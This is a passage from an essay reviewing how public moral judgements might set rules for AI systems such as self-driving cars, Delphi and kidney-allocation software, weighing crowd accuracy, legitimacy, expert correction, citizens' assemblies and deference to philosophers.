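Each participant has ratings of how well each option serves each value, weights for how much each value matters, and a limit on how far they will move from their own position. Software links people who are within each other's limits. It then moves each person's numbers a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling them back towards the person's original numbers. It drops links when people are too far apart, adds them when people come close enough, and repeats the process until everyone still linked shares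 one agreement.

The agreement minimises the members' total cost. For one rating, a person's cost is:

cost = ((agreed rating − own rating) / (1 − own weight on that value))²

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give an example of friends choosing how to travel. One friend rates private cars 7 out of 7 for safety and gives safety a weight of 0.2. Another rates them 3 and gives safety a weight of 0.6. If these two formed a group, their agreed rating would be 3.8, below the midpoint of 5 between their ratings. The friend who cares more about safety has four times as much influence on this rating, so the method includes a kind of weighting by intensity of concern.

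The team applied the method to 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. The loosest limit produced one group, and stricter limits produced 3, 8 and 45. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy was for the municipality to become a supplier of sustainable energy to the whole country, and another group ranked that policy last. With 45, many groups had only one member.

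People ended up closer to their own views in the smaller groups, which is unsurprising because a person alone would not have to compromise at all. The participants also never said how far they would compromise. The researchers calculated those limits from the distances between people's positions, so the number of agreements depended on how they chose to set the limits.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) train software to have a separate way of behaving for each group. The software learns from comparisons between pairs of whole action sequences. They assume that people nearly agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much they care about it. The method has been tried only on simulated societies.

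An earlier version of this work, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), acknowledges that people in multicultural societies may not share the same meanings. It also sorted travellers into groups that partly reflected their reasons for travelling, such as shopping or business. Different groups don't always hold different moral views, since someone hurrying to a meeting may have the same values as someone out shopping.

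Separate agreements work well when machines can treat each group separately, as phones can, or as a municipality's machines can if the groups live in different districts. They don't work in a crash between a passenger from one group and a pedestrian from another, because the car can follow only one group's agreement, and the pedestrian had no part in making the passenger's.

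## Why should public judgement set the standard, and should it be corrected first?

Even after we choose which public to ask, we still need a reason for a machine to do what they say. Suppose a carmaker installs the crash setting that most people favoured, and a car then kills a pedestrian by following it. The company could give the family three different justifications, each of which could fail even if the others held. It could say that the public was more likely than its engineers to know what is right, that a rule imposed on everybody needs everybody's say, or that nobody would have bought a car with a different setting.

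### Is a crowd likely to be right?

Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a combined judgement might be better than any individual's because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. The mathematics behind this idea comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who also discovered the voting cycles. His jury theorem is about an odd number of people, n, voting on two options, one of which is right. If each person is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, then:

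P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n people are right. In a large group, the share of people who are right settles close to p. So as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half.

A shared prejudice breaks the independence condition. This invented example compares two cases in which people are right 60 percent of the time overall. In the first, their mistakes are independent. In the second, a shared prejudice affects one question in four, so people are right 30 percent of the time on those questions and 70 percent of the time on the rest.

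| People voting | Majority is right: independent mistakes | Majority is right: shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

In the second version, one person's mistake is evidence that the question is affected, so the chance that the next person is also wrong rises from 40 to 47.5 percent. A large crowd is nearly always right about unaffected questions and nearly always wrong about affected ones. The size of the majority can't be used to tell them apart, because it is about 70 percent for both.

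Shared moral errors of this kind are common in history. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites past views about the subordinate role of women and the treatment of heretics, which were sometimes almost universal.

Steingrüber and Baum note that weaker versions of the theorem have less demanding conditions, but say that anyone relying on one must show that its conditions hold. They also point out that the theorem applies to experts. Eleven experts who are each right 80 percent of the time would reach the right majority verdict 99 percent of the time, about as often as 101 members of the public who are each right 60 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is awkward for people who want to consult the public because they doubt that there is one.

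### Legitimacy when people disagree

The argument for giving everyone a say doesn't require the public to be right. If designers knew which crash rule was correct, they could justify it by showing why. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, whether moral questions have a single true answer, and how anyone could find it. Steingrüber and Baum say this leaves a "justificatory gap", which supporters of public participation hope to fill politically. The rule would be acceptable because the people who live under it helped to choose it. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, wrote in 2018 of an "algorithmic social contract".

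Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different beliefs, rather than to find the "true" moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, add that developers have to be able to justify an AI system to the people it affects, and that its principles should therefore come from fair processes.

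Steingrüber and Baum consider two objections to letting experts set a machine's rules: that it gives experts authority they have no right to, and that it coerces everybody else. They find the coercion objection more promising, but it holds only if the rules really coerce people, the coercion is illegitimate without a public process, a public process can justify it, and experts have no other way to avoid the problem.

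The first of these is plausible for a kidney exchange, because a patient who loses out may have nowhere else to go. Somebody who dislikes one chatbot's values can often use another, which is presumably why Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against AI monopolies. The third is harder to defend, because people on the losing side of a vote still have to live under a rule they reject. Most visitors to the Moral Machine also presumably didn't think their answers gave a car permission to hit them.

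Savulescu and colleagues note that an unpopular law can be legitimate in a democracy if the public elected the people who passed it. They still think public support counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Training a machine on people's answers doesn't by itself give the public a say. Steingrüber and Baum explain that a company could fit a reward model to comparisons made by moral philosophers, or train a model on a constitution written by the public. With either method, somebody still has to decide whose judgements to use.

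### Public acceptance

The argument from public acceptance gives public judgement a smaller role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team say that experts needn't follow the public's preferences but should know what they are. Experts could then prepare for the public's reaction, explain unpopular decisions, and perhaps use public opinion as a tiebreaker when they disagree. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue similarly that a hospital that ignores the public's values may lose public support, and that people who pay for a public hospital have some right to see their values represented in it.

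This is a good reason to run surveys, but not a reason to think the public is right. If buyers avoided a car because it ignored race, the carmaker would lose sales, but that would not be evidence that the car should take race into account.

Following public judgements may not even produce acceptance, since Bonnefon and his colleagues found a gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. Savulescu and colleagues conclude from this gap that governments may have to offer incentives or use compulsion. People may also accept a rule because of how it was made. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that public processes such as Anthropic's constitution experiment could improve trust in important decisions.

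### From "is" to "ought"

Critics object that a fact about people, such as a survey result, cannot by itself show what a machine ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument is invalid because its premise contains nothing about what is right. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values would fix the logic, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because people regularly cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery.

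Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply this to the Moral Machine. A culture might value the lives of an ethnic minority less, and cars programmed to follow a full survey of its preferences would give those lives less priority. The website's designers avoided this by leaving race out. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that leaving it out was an ethical choice. The result doesn't accurately describe the culture, because it omits a real bias, and it isn't ethically sound, because nobody has examined the other preferences in the same way.

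The objection works against anyone who treats a survey as proof. But the argument from crowds also assumes that large groups are often right, and the argument from legitimacy assumes that people should have a say in the rules they live under. Those premises need defending, and neither implies that the public is always right. So designers have to explain why the survey matters, but the objection doesn't show that they should ignore it.

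### Delphi

The sharpest dispute about averaging people's moral judgements concerns Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021. Users typed a description of an act and got a verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. Users could also get agreement or disagreement with a statement, or a verdict on which of two acts was worse.

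Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Jiang and colleagues got the verdicts by combining five existing collections of short texts that crowdworkers had judged. Much of the text came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Where the collections recorded who the crowdworkers were, most were white and American.

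An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), adds that three crowdworkers judged whether each verdict was plausible, and their majority answer counted as correct. Three people is very few for a disputed question. If 60 percent of crowdworkers would accept a verdict, the majority of a random panel of three will still reject it about 35 percent of the time.

Talat and colleagues object to "the tyranny of the mean", so having more or better raters wouldn't satisfy them. They argue that the answer to a moral question can't be measured, unlike the weight of an ox, which the average of many guesses came very close to in a famous contest. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on average opinion could learn them. Societies have abandoned such views before, as with slavery, because some people argued against the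 majority. When a machine issues the average verdict, dissenters have nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

Jiang and colleagues gave an ethical reason for their approach, writing that building in principles from the top down would make researchers impose their own values, which is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". They also described Delphi as a model of what people think, mainly in the English-speaking United States, and they warned on their website against using its answers as advice.

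Talat and colleagues reply that a system sets norms when it tells people "you shouldn't", whatever its makers call it. That seems right, and some of Delphi's norms weren't about morality. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, it answered "It's bad", though doing so is unwise rather than unethical.

The concern about scientists' values is also reasonable, but collecting other people's judgements doesn't remove those values. Jiang and colleagues, not the public, chose the collections, the crowdworkers and the majority rule. Baum and Slavkovik argue more generally that combining people's views relocates moral theory rather than replacing it, often to a place where it is harder to see. They want designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge and revise them, but they don't conclude that designers should stop consulting people.

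The objection about debate applies most clearly to a model that nobody updates or can appeal against. It is weaker against a survey that informs public debate about a rule before any machine uses it. Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe without making moral judgements, as seat belts are. That would work for a chatbot that could decline to give moral verdicts, but a kidney exchange with two equally good sets of swaps still has to choose one.

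### Collective reflective equilibrium

If public judgements are useful but sometimes prejudiced, somebody could correct them before a machine follows them. Savulescu and colleagues adapt a method called reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls developed and which most people understand as a method for individuals. You compare your judgements about particular cases with your general principles, and revise both until they fit together. The collective version starts with the public's judgements:

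1. Researchers screen the data. They check that people understood the question and had time to think, that the sample represents the population, and that the answers don't depend on wording, order or mood.
2. Where possible, small groups of citizens discuss the issue, which helps to clarify what people meant and which principles they had in mind.
3. Policymakers, ethicists and other specialists compare the judgements with the leading moral theories and existing guidelines.
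4. They keep judgements that are widely held and fit several theories, and drop those that most theories reject, however popular they are. The resulting policy then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars using three theories. Their Kantian refuses to sacrifice some people's rights for the good of others, their utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being, and their contractualist asks what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. If five people are on one side and one is on the other, someone who didn't know which of the six they would be has a five in six chance of surviving if the car saves the five, and a one in two chance if the choice is made by tossing a coin.

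| Should the car favour... | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Younger people? | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large | Perhaps, for large gaps |
| Women? | No | No | No | No |
| People without disabilities? | No | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Only if the disability is very severe | Unresolved |

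Public judgement helps settle the first row. In one study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one, and two wanted to toss a coin. The last row needs evidence as well as argument, because people without disabilities tend to misjudge how satisfying life with a disability can be.

The verdict on sex is convincing, since it is hard to find any serious moral theory that would have a car prefer women. The other verdicts depend more on the procedure. In the first row, two theories outweigh the Kantian one, so the result depends on which theories someone chose to include. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready way to handle a popular judgement that some theories support and others reject, which is probably the most common case.

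Their screening also seems too lenient. They accept the Moral Machine's results as robust, partly because different groups of visitors gave similar answers. But most people in Bigman and Gray's first study chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. A preference that depends so heavily on the available options arguably fails the first step.

As another part of the screening, Savulescu and colleagues suggest using what people do to correct what they say. For example, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women in a survey said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while more than 90 percent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The comparison helps predict behaviour, but people don't always do what they think is right, so this correction could turn a survey of moral judgements back into a survey of wants.

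### The German rule

The German ethics commission, which the government formed in 2016, relied on experts in ethics, law and technology instead of a survey. Its 2017 ban on distinguishing between victims by personal features covers age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The ban matches Savulescu and colleagues' position on sex, but it also stops a car from considering large age differences, which they might allow.

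The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but also allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries. The Moral Machine team think this combines two contradictory opinions, each supported by some experts, and suggest that public preferences could help to decide between them. The two rules may be compatible if the second covers choices made before anyone in particular is in danger, such as how fast a car approaches a crossing. But an engineer would still want to know which rule applies when a car must hit either one person or five.

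A ban doesn't depend on how a survey words its questions, and it protects people whom the majority would sacrifice. But a commission can be wrong too, and a strict rule leaves little room to discover the mistake. Most people would find it strange to treat a ten-year-old and a ninety-year-old exactly alike in every emergency, so the commission's ban on distinguishing by age needs a better defence than expert agreement.

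### What people would say if they knew more

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct judgements without replacing the public's values. They take the idea from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. A study published in 1976 supported this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using software to predict what people would say about kidney patients if they were informed, rational and impartial.

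The first steps resemble the kidney surveys described earlier, except that participants also say which features should not affect who gets a kidney. Most of them ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth, among others. Researchers then estimate how each kind of error affects people's answers:

- To measure the effect of ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information and compare their choices.
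- To detect confusion, they vary the number of features or patients and look for judgements that change when the case gets more complicated.
- To reduce bias, they hide the features that participants ruled out. They also check whether other information, such as a postcode, is letting those features back in.

The software would then adjust its predictions accordingly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this "artificial improved democracy". They claim only that the corrected judgement is evidence of what is right, not that it is always right. Their example is a surgeon who has to choose a patient at three in the morning. If the surgeon's choice differs from the one predicted by a model of the surgeon's own corrected judgements, the surgeon has a reason to reconsider.

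This approach is appealing because it holds people to standards they already accept. Hardly anyone defends a judgement by saying that it came from ignorance or prejudice. But it is hard to decide what counts as being informed. Suppose participants are choosing between a heavy drinker and a light drinker. Telling them how often patients return to drinking might lower support for the heavy drinker, while telling them how strongly alcoholism runs in families might raise it. Both facts are relevant, and a researcher can influence the "informed" judgement by choosing which one to present, or which to present first.

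Confusion is also hard to identify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that a person who gives a feature more weight in complicated cases may be confused or may have a good reason. Several kidney interviewees thought that the importance of one feature depended on another, so software that "corrected" them would remove part of their moral view.

### Citizens' assemblies

Designers can let some people reflect on a question instead of predicting what people would think after reflection. A citizens' assembly brings together a small, representative group to hear evidence, question specialists and argue with each other. Members can explain their reasons and object to the question itself, neither of which the Moral Machine allowed. They can also notice when two facts support different conclusions.

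A small assembly is less certain to reflect what the population would think after careful discussion. If 55 percent of the population would then support a policy, a random assembly of 99 people would still contain a majority against it about one time in six. Discussion also makes people's mistakes less independent, because a confident speaker can persuade the whole room of something false. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe this problem in hospital ethics committees, whose members may listen more to some colleagues than to others with equally valid views.

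Savulescu and colleagues therefore combine assemblies with large surveys. The surveys show how many people hold a view, and the assemblies help to show why they hold it and whether it stands up to argument.

### Would people accept the corrected result?

Everybody outside the assembly will still have their old opinions, so a corrected judgement may seem no more theirs than an expert's would. In one online survey, researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans how far they agreed that each of seven methods leads to good policy. The methods included democracy, thinking about the issue for a long time, and a debate between well-intentioned experts. The researchers then asked respondents to imagine a future society in which everyone was far more intelligent, better educated and well-meaning, and in which the method reached the opposite of their own moral view.

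On average, people still agreed that each method would produce good policy. When a method led to the opposite of their own view on abortion, average agreement fell but stayed positive for six of the seven methods. The exception was going by what friends and family agreed with.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct public judgements, but it is weak evidence. The sample wasn't nationally representative, the questions didn't mention AI, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Participants also expected most methods to move towards their own views, and more than 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years. They might find it harder to accept being overruled by a carmaker's research department than by an imaginary society of wise and kind people.

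### Deferring to philosophers

The philosopher John Harris calls the idea of letting such preferences decide whom a car kills "outrageous in the extreme". If public judgements need so much correction, designers might do better to ask ethicists from the start.

In a 2020 survey published by PhilPeople, 1,736 respondents, mostly philosophers, said whether one ought to turn the trolley in the trolley problem, killing one person instead of five. About 63 percent accepted or leaned towards turning it, and 13 percent towards leaving it alone. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear, or thought it had no right answer.

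Among philosophers who took a side, about 83 percent would turn the trolley, close to the 90 percent of the public in the well-known study mentioned earlier. Deferring to philosophers would therefore not change the verdict here. Philosophers also do not seem to be moving toward agreement over time. In a comparison with a 2009 survey, support for turning the trolley fell from 68 to 66 percent, while opposition rose from 8 to 12 percent.

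Deference to philosophers would matter when most of them disagree with most of the public. A designer would then need reason to think the philosophers are more often right but, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker note, nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. Savulescu and colleagues add that the wording of a question affects philosophers too, and that their backgrounds may be unusual. Relying on them could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Officials could also pick philosophers who already agreed with them.

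Training in ethics can still be useful. Philosophers are good at finding contradictions and noticing cases where a rule works badly, and other people can check that work. A designer who adopts a rule because a philosopher's argument for it is good doesn't need to defer to the philosopher.

### Who does the correcting?

Whoever corrects the public's judgements has more influence than any respondent. In Savulescu and colleagues' procedure, policymakers and ethicists apply the theories and write the policy. They are meant to look for coherence between principles and the public's intuitions, rather than their own, but an outsider would struggle to tell whose intuitions they had used. In the kidney method, researchers edit the list of features and choose what information to provide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that editing can introduce bias, and plan to ask new participants whether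 the edited list is right.

Corrections are easiest to defend when they apply a standard that the respondents share. People who say that race shouldn't affect who gets a kidney have little reason to object if researchers remove its influence from their answers. This defence doesn't work for features such as a criminal record, which some participants wanted to count and others didn't, because removing their influence would favour one side.

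Designers can also divide the work between the public and experts. Steingrüber and Baum mention arrangements in which the public names the considerations that matter and experts add missing ones or veto some. An advantage of a veto is that people can see it, which may not be true of a correction inside a trained model.

To act on Baum and Slavkovik's demand for openness, designers could publish the uncorrected result beside the corrected one, with a reason for every change. They could also commit to their screening rules before they see any answers. Otherwise they will be tempted to look for flaws mainly in the answers they dislike.
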